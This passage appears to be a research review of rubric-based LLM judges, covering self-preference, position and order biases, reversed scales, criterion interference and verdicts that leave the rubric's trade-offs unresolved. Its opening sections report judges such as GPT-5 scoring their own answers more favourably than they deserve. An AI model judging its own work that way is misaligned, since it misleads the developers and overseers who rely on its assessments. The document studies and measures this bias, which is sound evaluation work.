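The reference verdict is a source of error. GPT-oss-120B was one of the five models on the panel, so it helped set the reference verdicts on its own answers. When Pombal and colleagues left each judge's family out of the vote, GPT-oss's ratio rose from 1.00 to 1.26 and GPT-5's from 1.54 to 1.67. The ratios also depend on which generators are compared. When only generators of similar quality were included, GPT-5's ratio was 1.38, and Qwen 235B's fell from 1.12 to 0.95. GPT-5's self-preference is therefore well supported, but the ratios close to 1 could fall above or below it depending on the panel and the comparison.

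### Which criteria invite self-preference

HealthBench sorts its criteria by theme, such as emergency referrals, and by the quality they assess, such as accuracy or completeness. Some criteria are negative, meaning that an answer loses points for meeting them. Pombal and colleagues used a regression on 211,872 verdicts to find which of these properties go with self-preference. An odds ratio of 2 in the table means that the property raises the odds of an undeserved favourable verdict twice as much for the judge's own answers as for other models' answers:

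| Property of the criterion | Odds ratio | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Theme: communication | 6.5 | 1.1–38 |
| Theme: emergency referrals | 2.2 | 1.2–3.9 |
| Theme: global health | 2.1 | 1.1–4.1 |
| Theme: complex responses | 1.5 | 1.1–2.0 |
| Negative criterion | 1.08 | 1.01–1.16 |
| Quality: instruction following | 0.95 | 0.80–1.12 |
| Quality: communication | 0.97 | 0.83–1.13 |

The figure for the communication theme is striking but very uncertain. The effect of negative criteria is better established but small. Marking a negative criterion such as "is overly verbose" as met requires the judge to find a fault in the answer, and it seems slightly less likely to do so when the answer is its own.

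Pombal and colleagues describe communication and emergency criteria as more prone to self-preference than accuracy criteria, but their regression compares the themes with criteria that have no theme. It compares only the qualities, such as instruction following, with accuracy, and none differs significantly. Instruction following has the lowest estimated self-preference, which fits the idea that easily verified criteria are safer, but the difference could be due to chance.

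The results suggest that rubric criteria should ask for something the judge can point to in the text. "Tells the user to call an ambulance now" depends less on the judge's taste than "conveys the urgency appropriately". A positive criterion is better than a negative one when a specific statement would show that the fault is absent. For the Moon question, "says that the Moon turns once per orbit" covers most of what "claims that the Moon does not turn" is meant to catch. Just adding "not" to the old criterion would still leave the judge looking for the same fault.

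This advice is inferred from which existing criteria went wrong. Pombal and colleagues did not test it by rewriting criteria and measuring the bias again, and criteria about emergencies may differ from others in ways that rewording would not change.

### Is it the criteria or the format?

Pombal and colleagues used the nine open-weight judges to compare checklists with direct scoring and pairwise comparison on IFEval. Self-preference was about as strong with direct scoring as with checklists, and much stronger with pairwise comparison. Marking one criterion at a time produced slightly more self-preference than marking them all at once.

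The judges received the same criteria in every format. In the pairwise test, they chose which answer satisfied the criteria better, and in direct scoring they stated what fraction of the criteria an answer met. Explicit criteria therefore can't explain direct scoring's advantage over pairwise comparison. The advantage probably comes from removing the rival answer, so the judge no longer has to choose between its own text and someone else's. We can't tell from this experiment whether direct scoring without criteria would have been more biased.

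A checklist may also limit the damage when the bias appears. Pombal and colleagues used the checklist marks to decide which of two outputs should win. When a judge wrongly favoured its own losing output, 88% to 98% of these errors turned the loss into a tie, and the rest turned it into a win. But IFEval prompts have only one or two criteria on average, which makes ties easy to produce, so a longer checklist could give a different result.

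Structured criteria can also be used within pairwise comparison. In one format, the judge picks the better answer on each of relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity before it names an overall winner. On pairs of answers that two other models had scored almost equally, this reduced self-preference by an average of 31.5% in four judges that had strongly favoured their own answers. Asking the judges to reason step by step did not reliably help and sometimes made the bias slightly worse.

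Most of the reduction came from one judge, Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat, whose bias fell by 69.9%. The other three must have improved by less than 20% on average. The prompt also limited the judge's output to a single letter, its final choice, so it never wrote down the five separate decisions. The reduction may come from naming the five qualities rather than from judging them separately.

Another possible cause is that the verdicts became less consistent. The measure counts a judge as favouring itself only if it picks its own answer in both orders. A prompt that made the judge change its verdict more often when the order was swapped would therefore lower the measured self-preference without making the judge fairer. The judges still recognised clearly better answers, but position bias mostly affects close pairs, the kind used here.

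### Ranking with and without a rubric

Ansari and colleagues tested more directly whether criteria help. In their main experiment, judges scored the clinical answers on five criteria before ranking them. For 100 randomly chosen questions, the judges also ranked the same answers on overall quality, without criteria.

The average Answer Rank Bias was 1.22 places with the rubric (95% interval 1.18–1.26) and 1.26 places without it (1.16–1.36). The first figure covers all 620 questions and the second only the 100, but they show no sign of a meaningful reduction in bias. The rubric changed the rankings very little overall. Judges' rankings with and without it agreed on 91.5% of pairs and had the same best answer 87.1% of the time.

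Ansari and colleagues conclude that rubric design does not effectively control self-preference, but their test does not support so broad a conclusion. They told the judges in the prompt that the ranking need not follow the scores. A judge could therefore score every answer carefully and then rank the answers by general impression. The test shows only that having judges score answers on five criteria does not remove the bias from their overall ranking. A stricter method would calculate the ranking from the scores.

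There is some evidence that this would not be enough. In the simulated conversations between doctors and patients, Ansari and colleagues put all judges' rubric scores on a common scale to remove differences in strictness. Judges still scored their own conversations 0.25 to 0.30 standard deviations higher than outside judges did. But the criteria were broad questions, such as how useful a response is for good clinical care, scored from 0 to 5 with no description of the levels in between. A checklist of specific medical facts would leave the judge less freedom.

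### Studies that find no self-preference

The best evidence in favour of detailed rubrics comes from exam grading. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, used 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams. GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort, answered the questions and graded all the answers. Most questions came with an official answer, a marking scheme or both. The average scores, as a share of full marks, were:

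| Judge | Luna's answers | Sonnet's answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.874 | 0.886 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.861 | 0.864 |

Both judges scored Sonnet's answers slightly higher, Luna by a larger margin. After removing the effects of judge strictness and answer quality, each judge favoured the other model's answers by less than one point in 100.

Lin also removed parts of the rubric for twelve of the questions. Removing the criteria and score levels but keeping the official answer made no measurable difference. The share of the variation in scores that came from the answers rather than the graders was 0.880 before and 0.888 after. Without the official answer, that share fell to 0.628 and scores rose by 7.4 points out of 100, so nearly all of the rubric's effect came from the official answer.

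The study does not show that a rubric *removed* self-preference, because Lin does not report how much the judges favoured their own answers without the rubric. These two models may not favour themselves on such questions anyway. The answers were also very good, with average scores close to full marks, which left judges little room to add undeserved points.

Two other benchmarks report similar results. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compares judges' scores on each criterion with human scores for the same answers. It finds no significant family preference in any of three model families, with all estimates within 0.04 standard deviations of zero. This is stronger evidence than a comparison among models alone because it uses human scores as the control. In *CAREBench* (2026), a benchmark of child-safety risks, comparisons between models changed little with the choice of judge. That rules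 out a large distortion of those comparisons, but not a bias smaller than the normal variation between runs.

In the story experiment by Chae and colleagues, judges using a graded rubric showed almost no average self-preference without labels. This result can't be credited to the rubric, because the experiment had no judges without one for comparison and the selections contained none of the judges' own prose.

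These findings are compatible with GPT-5's leniency towards its own code. The GPT-5 judge had to work out what each program would do, while the exam judges could usually compare an answer with an official one. For the Moon question, a rubric that includes a short correct explanation of tidal locking would give the judge something to check its own beliefs against. If the rubric only requires the explanation to be "accurate", the judge has to rely on the same beliefs it used to write its answer.

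## What new biases does a rubric introduce?

A rubric adds score levels, numbers, neighbouring criteria and sometimes worked examples to the judge's prompt. Their order and numbering should not affect the verdict, but when researchers rearranged each of them and kept the answer fixed, the verdict often changed.

### Position bias inside a graded rubric

A judge with a five-level rubric reads five descriptions and picks the one that fits best. Xu and colleagues point out that this is a multiple-choice question. The judge can therefore favour a level because of its position in the list. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) had already compared levels listed from 1 to 5, from 5 to 1 and in random order.

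The usual order hides this bias. If a judge often gives a 5 when 5 comes last, it may favour the last option, or the answers may simply be good. Xu and colleagues therefore had each answer judged ten times, with the levels in five forward and five reverse rotations:

| Rotation | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
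| Forward | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| Forward | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Forward | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Forward | 5 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Reverse | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Reverse | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Reverse | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 |
| Reverse | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| Reverse | 1 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 |

Across the ten orders, every score appears exactly twice in every position. If a judge gives an answer a 4 in all ten orders, it therefore picks each position 20% of the time. If it instead ignores the answer and always picks the option in position 5, its scores average 3. Any departure from 20% beyond chance is therefore a sign of position bias, regardless of the quality of the answers.

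Xu and colleagues ran six open-weight judges on 2,816 items from four datasets of chat answers, stories and news summaries. The table gives their results on the summaries in SummEval. The last column is the gain in correlation with human scores from averaging over the ten orders, compared with judging ten times in the usual order:

| Judge | Picks first option | Picks last option | Gain in correlation (95% interval) |
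|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | 0.083 (0.057 to 0.108) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | 0.018 (0.003 to 0.033) |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | 0.050 (0.027 to 0.072) |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | 0.011 (−0.003 to 0.026) |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | 0.035 (0.014 to 0.055) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | 0.027 (0.010 to 0.045) |

Gemma-3-27B picked the last option almost three times as often as the first, while GPT-OSS-20B picked the first more often than the last. All six models received the same prompts, so the direction of the bias depends on the model.

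To separate position from content, Xu and colleagues also fitted a model in which the appeal of score $\ell$ for item $i$ at position $s$ is

$$u_{i\ell s} = \gamma_{i\ell} + \beta_\ell + \alpha_s$$

Here $\gamma$ is how well the description fits the item, $\beta$ is the judge's general bias toward that score, and $\alpha$ is the effect of the position. Averaged over the four datasets, the standard deviation of $\alpha$ was 0.72 for Gemma-3-27B and 0.15 for GPT-OSS-120B. Since $e^{0.72}$ is about 2.1, a position one standard deviation above average roughly doubles an option's odds in Gemma against an equally fitting option in an average position.

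Rewording the prompt helped little. Across the judges, the average spread of $\alpha$ was 0.377 with the standard prompt and 0.373 with an instruction to ignore the order. Step-by-step checking lowered it to 0.347, and writing the levels as prose raised it to 0.455. Adding two worked reference points, one at each end of the scale, lowered it the most, to 0.249.

Changing the number of levels is not a reliable fix either. For five of the six judges, position bias was lowest with three or five levels and highest with two or nine. With two levels, Gemma-3-27B's bias was equivalent to choosing one position about 59% of the time and the other 41%. Xu and colleagues made the shorter scales by keeping evenly spaced descriptions from the original rubric, so a middling answer may have fitted neither of the two that remained. Position may have less effect on a checklist criterion that an answer clearly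 meets or fails. According to *Autorubric* (2026), judges tend to cluster their scores at the extremes of graded scales, which is a reason to prefer coarser ones. Three levels is a reasonable compromise between the two findings.

### What averaging over orders gains

Xu and colleagues conclude that removing the bias improves agreement with people only for strongly biased judges. Their results on HANNA, a set of human-written stories, support this. The correlation rose by 0.070 to 0.076 for GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3.5-27B and Gemma-3-27B, and did not clearly change for the other three judges. The pattern holds less well on SummEval, where Qwen3.5-9B gained more than Gemma-3-27B despite a much weaker bias.

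This is partly due to how correlation works. When the levels always run from 1 to 5, a preference for the last option is also a preference for high scores. If this bias raises every score by half a point, the correlation with human scores stays the same. The bias does harm when it shifts some scores more than others, for instance by turning a doubtful 3 into a 5 while leaving a clear 2 unchanged. A weak bias rarely does this, so removing it changes little.

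Averaging across orders also produces finer scores. The judges ran at a temperature of 0, which makes a model's output nearly repeatable, so ten runs with the same order mostly return the same whole number. Ten different orders can average to 3.6, which may match the average of several human ratings better even if the judge has no consistent preference for a position. Repeating one order ten times gave only 8% of the gain from ten balanced orders.

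Three balanced orders gave 70% of that gain and five gave 87%. Random orders did about as well as balanced ones, because they too put each score in each position equally often on average. A developer can therefore shuffle the levels and average three readings, which takes three times the compute of one. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, use less compute by shuffling the answer options for each verdict but running the judge only once. As with randomly ordered answer pairs, this evens out the bias over many verdicts but doesn't correct any single one.

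The order can matter a great deal when scores are used to pick a winner. Xu and colleagues ranked four candidate answers to each prompt, once by their scores in the usual order and once by their average scores over ten orders. The top answer changed on 15% to 41% of prompts, depending on the judge and dataset. Position bias is probably not the only reason, because the rate was 21% to 38% even for GPT-OSS-120B, which has almost no position preference on average. With only five possible scores, candidates will often tie for first place, and averaging over ten orders can break the tie. Whatever the reason, the user in best-of-N selection or the model in training still gets a different answer.

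### The order of the criteria

When a judge scores several criteria in one prompt, their order also matters. Xu and colleagues rotated the six criteria of HANNA and the four of SummEval in the same way, this time without written descriptions of the levels. In 58 of 60 combinations of judge and criterion, the score depended significantly on the criterion's position in the list.

The average gap between a criterion's scores in its best and worst positions ranged from 0.21 to 0.53 points on a five-point scale, depending on the judge and dataset. The largest single gap was 0.80 points, for Qwen3.5-9B on SummEval. On HANNA, the same judge scored "engagement" 0.52 points above its own average when the criterion was listed first and 0.25 below when it was listed fourth, so reordering the criteria could change a story's engagement score by about three quarters of a point.

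Averaging over rotated orders improved the correlation with human scores in 6 of 12 cases, and random orders again did about as well. Shuffling the criteria for each answer requires no extra calls. A developer can check for the problem by scoring a sample of answers with the list forwards and backwards, which doubles the calls for that sample only. The judges in this experiment gave scores without explanations, so the effect may be smaller when a judge first writes an analysis of each criterion.

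### Reversing the numbers

In *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept the criteria the same but reversed the scoring scale. On the normal scale, 5 is excellent and 1 is very poor, while on the reversed scale 1 is excellent. A judge that follows the descriptions should give the same result on both scales once a reversed score $s$ is converted back to $6 - s$.

Judges sometimes disagree with themselves even on an unchanged prompt. Kim and colleagues therefore ran the normal scale twice and measured

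$$\text{deficit} = \text{agreement of two normal runs} - \text{agreement of normal and reversed runs}$$

They tested seven judges on five benchmarks. The deficit was positive in 34 of the 35 combinations and above 2 percentage points in 30. Four of the judges show the range on SummEval:

| Judge | Two normal runs agree | Normal and reversed runs agree | Deficit in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 90% | 65% | 25 |
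| Gemma 4 31B | 98% | 81% | 17 |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 82% | 4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 81% | 78% | 3 |

Gemma almost always gives the same scores when a run is repeated unchanged, so nearly all of the disagreement between its normal and reversed runs comes from the reversal. Comparing only those two runs makes Gemma look as robust as GPT-5.4.

On SummEval, six of the seven judges had their smallest deficit on factual consistency, which a judge can check against the source article. Coherence and relevance, which need a more general impression, were more sensitive. Kim and colleagues suggest only as a hypothesis that qualities with more checkable criteria are less sensitive, since safety was among the more sensitive qualities on another benchmark even though its criteria were fairly explicit.

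A deficit doesn't show that the normal scores are wrong. High numbers usually mean high quality, so people might also make mistakes on a reversed scale. But Gemma was sometimes more accurate with the reversed scale. On RewardBench, averaging a normal and a reversed score was 2.84 points more accurate than averaging two normal scores, but only 0.19 points more accurate than averaging two reversed ones, so two reversed scores were 2.65 points more accurate than two normal ones.

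Kim and colleagues recommend averaging the scores from the two directions, which takes one extra call per answer. This improved accuracy over a single normal score in 17 of 21 comparisons on the pairwise benchmarks. Their fairer test compared it with two calls in the same direction, for four judges on five benchmarks. The mixed average did not clearly beat both alternatives in any of these 20 settings. The reversal is therefore more useful for testing a judge than as a routine correction. Scoring a few hundred answers three times, twice in the normal direction and once reversed, is enough to choose a judge with a small deficit.

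### Verdicts that change with the neighbouring criteria

A checklist has no levels to rearrange, but a judge usually reads several criteria in the same prompt, so its verdict on one may depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) tests this by having judges mark each answer twice, once with a separate call for each criterion and once with all criteria in a single call.

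On HealthBench, with at most ten criteria per conversation, Qwen3-32B gave the same verdicts on the whole checklist in only 36% of cases. Repeated runs of the same prompt agreed at least 98% of the time, so random variation can't explain most of the disagreement. Individual verdicts still matched 88.7% of the time. If each has an independent 11.3% chance of changing, a list of eight or nine criteria will match in full in 34% to 38% of cases, close to the observed rate.

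Longer lists of criteria affected scores more than met-or-not-met verdicts. On ResearchQA, a set of scientific questions with criteria scored from 0 to 4, the average difference between Qwen3-32B's separate and joint scores rose from 0.20 points with two criteria to 0.36 with eight. On HealthBench, agreement between separate and joint verdicts hardly changed, from 89.5% with two criteria to 88.4% with eight. Adding irrelevant criteria from other conversations also changed the judgments. When these made up 40% of the ResearchQA list, all of Qwen3-32B's scores on the original criteria stayed the same in only 20% of cases.

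Judging several criteria in one call can raise some scores and lower others. In one example, Qwen3-14B gave an answer about business ethics 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factual support when it judged them separately. In a joint call, comprehension rose to 4 and factual support fell to 2. These changes cancel in the total, so a developer who looked only at total scores would miss them.

### One criterion per call, or all at once?

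Judging each criterion in a separate call prevents interference between criteria and effects of criterion order, because the judge reads only one criterion at a time. In *RubricEval*, Pan, Lin and colleagues (2026) also found that separate calls were more accurate than joint calls on a benchmark of 3,486 verdicts about whether answers follow instructions.

The benchmark probably favours separate calls because of how it was built. Four judges first marked whole checklists in joint calls, and only the criteria on which they disagreed were kept. The judges then re-marked each of these criteria in a separate call, and their agreement in this second round supplied many of the reference labels.

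Smaller judges may benefit from seeing the other criteria. On HealthBench, Qwen3-8B agreed with GPT-4.1's verdicts on 72.9% of criteria when it judged each one in a separate call and 77.3% when it judged them together. Qwen3-32B agreed slightly more often with separate calls (83.0% against 81.5%). GPT-4.1's verdicts are an imperfect reference, but these figures are a reason not to assume that separate verdicts are right whenever the two formats differ. Separate marking also slightly increased self-preference in Pombal and colleagues' IFEval test.

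Ten criteria mean ten calls instead of one, but the cost grows less than tenfold. Suppose the question and answer take 1,000 tokens, each criterion takes 50, and the judge writes 60 tokens about each:

| Format | Calls | Tokens read | Tokens written | Cost if a written token costs five times a read one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at once | 1 | 1,500 | 600 | 4,500 units |
| One per call | 10 | 10,500 | 600 | 13,500 units |

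The cost triples because the judge reads the same answer ten times but writes no more than before. Rao and Callison-Burch likewise report that separate calls increase the cost by far less than they increase the number of requests. They tested three LLM judges on nine human-labelled datasets, using both separate calls and a single call, and the choice did not change their main conclusions about how these judges compare with cheaper classifier-like models.

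For a benchmark that publishes results for each criterion, separate calls are worth the extra compute. In training, where a judge may score millions of answers, a developer can run both formats on a sample and keep the joint format if the verdicts rarely differ. A compromise is to mark the whole list in two random orders, then re-mark individually only the criteria whose verdict changed. This adapts the first steps of Pan and colleagues' labelling method, but they used four judges and did not test it with one.

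Developers who can retrain the judge can also use its own separate-call reasoning to train its joint-call reasoning, as *Mitigating Rubric Interference* does. On ResearchQA, this raised the share of fully matching lists from 22% to 59% for Qwen3-8B. On HealthBench, it brought no improvement for Qwen3-32B, and Qwen3-8B's agreement with GPT-4.1 in joint calls fell from 77.3% to 73.1%. Consistency with its separate verdicts evidently did not make Qwen3-8B more accurate.

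### Predicting the verdict without the answer

If a criterion's wording alone pushes a judge towards "met" or "not met", the verdict should be predictable without seeing the answer. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained a small text classifier to predict verdicts from the text of each criterion alone. The verdicts came from a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, which marked four models' answers against HealthBench criteria.

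Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on each of the two verdicts, was 80% to 88%, compared with 50% for guessing. Its raw accuracy on Gemma's answers was 82.6%, which is lower than the 89.4% that always choosing the most common verdict would score on the main HealthBench set.

A verdict can be predictable without being biased. For the Moon question, almost every answer will meet "says that the Moon turns once per orbit" and few will meet "names the Earth's tidal pull as the cause". Anyone could guess the usual verdicts from the criteria, even if the judge were perfect. A useful control would be to train the same classifier on human verdicts and see whether the judge's are easier to predict.

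Bagaria and colleagues recognised this problem and added two experiments with matched pairs. In the first, another small model wrote one answer to satisfy a criterion and one to violate it. Across 493 pairs, the results can be compared with those of a judge that tosses a coin for each answer:

| Verdicts on the two answers | Qwen2.5-7B | Coin toss |
|---|---|---|
| Passes only the good answer | 37.7% | 25% |
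| Passes only the bad answer | 17.8% | 25% |
| Same verdict on both | 44.4% | 50% |

The judge did only moderately better than chance. The researchers inspected the pairs by hand, but some answers may still have missed their purpose.

The second experiment kept the answer the same and replaced the criterion with its opposite, so exactly one of the two versions should be met. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of Gemma's answers and 32.2% of Llama's. In most of the other cases, the judge marked both versions as not met. The judge seems to default strongly to "not met", though the experiments can't show whether the wording of the criteria causes this. They also cover only one small, older judge, and a stronger one may do much better.

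A developer can easily repeat this test by writing the opposite of each of 50 criteria, having the judge mark both versions, and looking for pairs where it accepts both or neither. This takes one extra call per criterion, plus some time to check that the opposites are accurate. If many pairs fail, switching to a different judge will probably help more than writing a new rubric.

### Worked examples with too many passes

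Developers often add a few worked examples to show a judge how to apply a standard. Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026), in *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, tested whether the mix of verdicts in these examples influences new verdicts. Llama 3.1 8B compared short answers about videos with reference answers and accepted or rejected each one. The researchers kept 200 answers from each of two datasets fixed and changed only the four examples in the judge's prompt. Two human annotators judged the same answers, and another model settled their disagreements:

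| Accepted examples out of four | Judge accepts, NExT-QA | Judge accepts, MSVD-QA |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 58.0% | 64.0% |
| 2 (first set) | 55.5% | 61.5% |
| 2 (second set) | 55.0% | 66.0% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 83.0% |
| Human verdicts | 56.5% | 63.5% |

When given three examples of accepted answers, the judge had an acceptance rate 29.5 points above the human rate on one dataset and 19.5 points above it on the other. When given three examples of rejected answers, it stayed close to the human rate. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the judge is already slightly biased towards acceptance, so accepted examples strengthen that bias, while rejected examples must first offset it.

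An ordinary accuracy check could miss the problem. On NExT-QA, the judge made 33 false acceptances and 30 false rejections with one accepted example, and 66 false acceptances and 7 false rejections with three. Total errors rose only from 63 to 73, but nearly all of them now inflated the score of the model under test.

The evidence for the one-sided effect is weak because only one set of examples was tested in each direction. The set with three accepted examples also had a different mix of question types. Still, accuracy differed by only about nine points between question types in a related test, so the mix is unlikely to explain a jump of 20 to 30 points.

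Balancing the verdicts in the examples requires no extra calls, but it is easy to forget because people naturally use good answers to show what a standard means. The choice of examples also matters in other ways. With one example instead of four, the acceptance rate on the full NExT-QA test ranged from 53% to 71% across five random draws, partly because the examples also influenced the model that wrote the answers. Ahmad and colleagues recommend averaging over at least four draws, which at least quadruples the number of judge calls.

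## Does the verdict follow from the rubric?

Even if a judge marks every criterion correctly, unaffected by order or wording, its preferences can decide the winner in two ways. Its overall verdict may not match its marks, or the rubric may not determine a winner. The clinical study by Ansari and colleagues allowed for a mismatch between verdict and marks.

### Does the judge follow its own scores?

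Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, measured how closely judges follow their own scores on the 500 questions of Arena-Hard. Four judges compared each tested model's answer with a baseline answer. In a single reply, the judge compared the two on correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style, considered how much each criterion should count for that task, and gave an overall verdict. Every comparison used a five-step scale from "A is much better" to "B is much better", which the researchers turned into numbers. They then fitted a regression:

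$$o_i = \beta_0 + \sum_{j=1}^{5} \beta_j f_{ij} + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $o_i$ is the overall verdict on comparison $i$, $f_{ij}$ is the judge's own score on criterion $j$, and $\beta_j$ is the weight that fits best across all comparisons. *Schematic adherence* is the R² of this regression, the share of the variation in overall verdicts that the criterion scores account for. A judge that always applied the same weights would get 1. The researchers also fitted a version with squares and products of the scores, and used whichever R² was higher:

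| Judge | Fixed weights | With squares and products |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.70 | 0.74 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning on | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| QwQ-32B, reasoning off | 0.37–0.38 | 0.39–0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning on | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, reasoning off | 0.07–0.10 | 0.10–0.13 |

*Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (Feuer, Rosenblatt and Elachqar, 2026) cites the range from 0.10 to 0.74 and treats the unexplained variation as "implicit bias" from outside the rubric. That goes too far, because a lot of variation can be unexplained even when the judge is unbiased.

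The judges were prompted to reconsider the weights for every task, but the regression uses one set of weights for all tasks. Suppose a judge decides half the questions on correctness alone and the other half on style alone. Every verdict follows exactly from its scores, but if the two scores are uncorrelated and vary equally, the best fixed weights are ½ each and R² is only 0.5. If the scores instead have a correlation of $\rho$, R² is $(1+\rho)/2$. Feuer and colleagues found rank correlations above 0.93 between most criteria. If scores on individual comparisons correlate that strongly, shifting weights would leave less than 4% of the variance unexplained in this example, far below the roughly 90% left unexplained for DeepSeek. If only the models' average scores correlate that strongly, shifting weights could leave much more unexplained.

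Technical failures are another possible cause of the unexplained variation. When the researchers' program couldn't find a score in the judge's reply, it recorded a tie. Without reasoning, this happened in 13% to 17% of DeepSeek's judgments, compared with less than 0.1% of GPT-4o-mini's. These failures are probably not the main cause, though, because QwQ's failure rate was 5.2% with one group of tested models and 0.8% with another, yet about 60% of the variation stayed unexplained in both.

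The remainder could be random noise, a response to real merit that the rubric omits, or bias. A developer could begin to separate these by running the same comparisons several times to estimate the noise, then adding the answers' length, position and generator to the regression.

A high R² doesn't show that a judge is fair. A judge that gave its own answers an extra point on every criterion and then averaged the scores would have an R² of 1. The high correlations between criteria also suggest that one general impression may shape several scores at once. Conciseness was an exception, but the judges largely ignored it in their overall verdicts, so including it in the rubric probably did little to counter length bias.

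### When the criteria disagree

The Moon checklist shows how a rubric can leave the winner open. Only the plain answer names the tidal pull, and only the bulleted one gives the length of an orbit. Both meet the other two criteria, which have weights of 1.0 and 0.9. Exchanging the remaining two weights reverses the result:

| Weight of tidal pull | Weight of orbit length | Plain answer | Bulleted answer |
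|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.76 | 0.90 |

A reader who wants to know why the Moon always shows us the same face would choose the upper weights, and someone making a lunar calendar might choose the lower ones. If the rubric lists the criteria without weights, it is consistent with either answer winning.

Pan, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Do Not Decide*, state this as a rule. Let $x_k$ be answer A's score minus answer B's on criterion $k$, and let $W$ be the set of all weightings that the rubric permits. The rubric supports a win for A only if

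$$\min_{w \in W} \sum_k w_k x_k > 0$$

and a win for B only if the maximum of the same sum is below zero. For the Moon answers, the sum ranges from −0.14 to +0.14, so the rubric supports neither. If one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none, it wins under any positive weights. The difficult cases are conflicts, in which each answer is better on something. Pan and colleagues use the term *silent value completion* for naming a winner in a conflict without stating the extra assumption behind the choice.

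To test for this, they had a program write answers to simple tasks, such as which of two numbers is larger. The five criteria were correctness, completeness, format, a word limit and a required word, so the correct marks were known exactly. They then used an ordinary prompt to ask six open models, without reasoning, which answer was better overall, with a tie allowed. Some conflicts between criteria stayed unresolved even when correctness had to count at least as much as completeness, and completeness at least as much as the rest. The models still named a winner in 97% to 100% of these conflicts.

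These choices did not reflect a stable set of hidden values. Swapping the order of the answers changed 22% to 65% of verdicts, depending on the model. Even the single set of weights that best fitted a model's choices in the conflicts was inconsistent with at least 13% of them, and for one model with 32%.

In the next test, the models didn't need to read the answers, because the prompt gave them the correct result on each criterion. It also told them to return "underdetermined" in every conflict and prohibited majority voting. All six models handled every case without a conflict correctly, but they still named a winner in 9% to 81% of the 1,345 conflicts, depending on the model. Of these more than 2,200 choices, only 577 stayed the same when the answers swapped places. All 577 favored the answer that was better on more criteria, which is the majority rule that the prompt had prohibited.

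Reasoning almost eliminated verdicts that the rubric didn't support. Pan and colleagues gave three models every possible combination of results on the five criteria. With reasoning off, the models named an unsupported winner in 2,075 of the 9,720 judgments where the criteria conflicted. With reasoning on, they did so in 2.

But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric omits. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol judged 200 pairs of answers on which the criteria conflicted, seeing each pair in both orders. With an explicit rule to withhold a verdict in conflicts, it named no winner in any of the 400 cases. Without the rule, it named one in 176, although "underdetermined" was still an option. In 119 of those, its reply gave no reason for favouring one criterion over another. It named a winner in 5% of cases where each answer was better on one criterion, 66% of two-against-one cases and 96% of four-against-one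 cases. When one answer led on more criteria, the model never picked the other.

Counting criteria is a sensible default, and many users would prefer it to no verdict. But it gives every criterion equal weight, so four criteria about style could outweigh one about a safety warning, even if nobody chose that. Bias can also affect the verdict when the rubric leaves the trade-off open, because the judge picks the weights after reading the answers. We can't tell from the experiment whether judges pick weights that favour their own answers, because a program wrote all the answers.

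### Computing the total outside the judge

The obvious fix is to have the judge mark only the criteria and let a program add up the marks with weights chosen in advance. For example, in *LifeSearch* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, the judge marks each criterion pass or fail. The score is then calculated as a weighted average, as in the Moon example, with weights set by human annotators.

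Computing the verdict as a weighted sum of the criterion scores stops the judge from ignoring conciseness or changing the weights to suit an answer, so its schematic adherence is 1 by construction. But a weighted sum can't treat one dangerous error as fatal unless the developer adds a separate rule. In the training experiment by Gunjal and colleagues, letting the judge choose the overall score worked better than the weighted sum.

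The weights matter more when the criteria conflict more often. Pan and colleagues examined 30,425 chatbot comparisons from HUMAINE, a dataset in which people rated two models on four criteria and also chose an overall winner. In 78% of the comparisons, one model was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, so it would have the higher weighted score under any positive weights. This may be why *From Structure to Validity* (2026) found no consistent gain from changing the weights while keeping the criteria and the judge's marks fixed. Changing the weights can still have a large effect on the few pairs where the criteria conflict, even if the average over all pairs barely moves.

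For those pairs, someone has to make a value choice. In 756 of the HUMAINE comparisons, three criteria favoured one model and the fourth favoured the other. If every criterion must have between 20% and 40% of the weight, the model favoured by three criteria always wins. In 238 of these comparisons, the fourth criterion was trust, ethics and safety. If it can have up to 55% of the weight, the winner in all 238 depends on the weights chosen. Weighting the criteria equally is also a value choice. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) notes that judges with rubrics typically do this, so a doubtful verdict on tone counts as much as a near-certain one on length.

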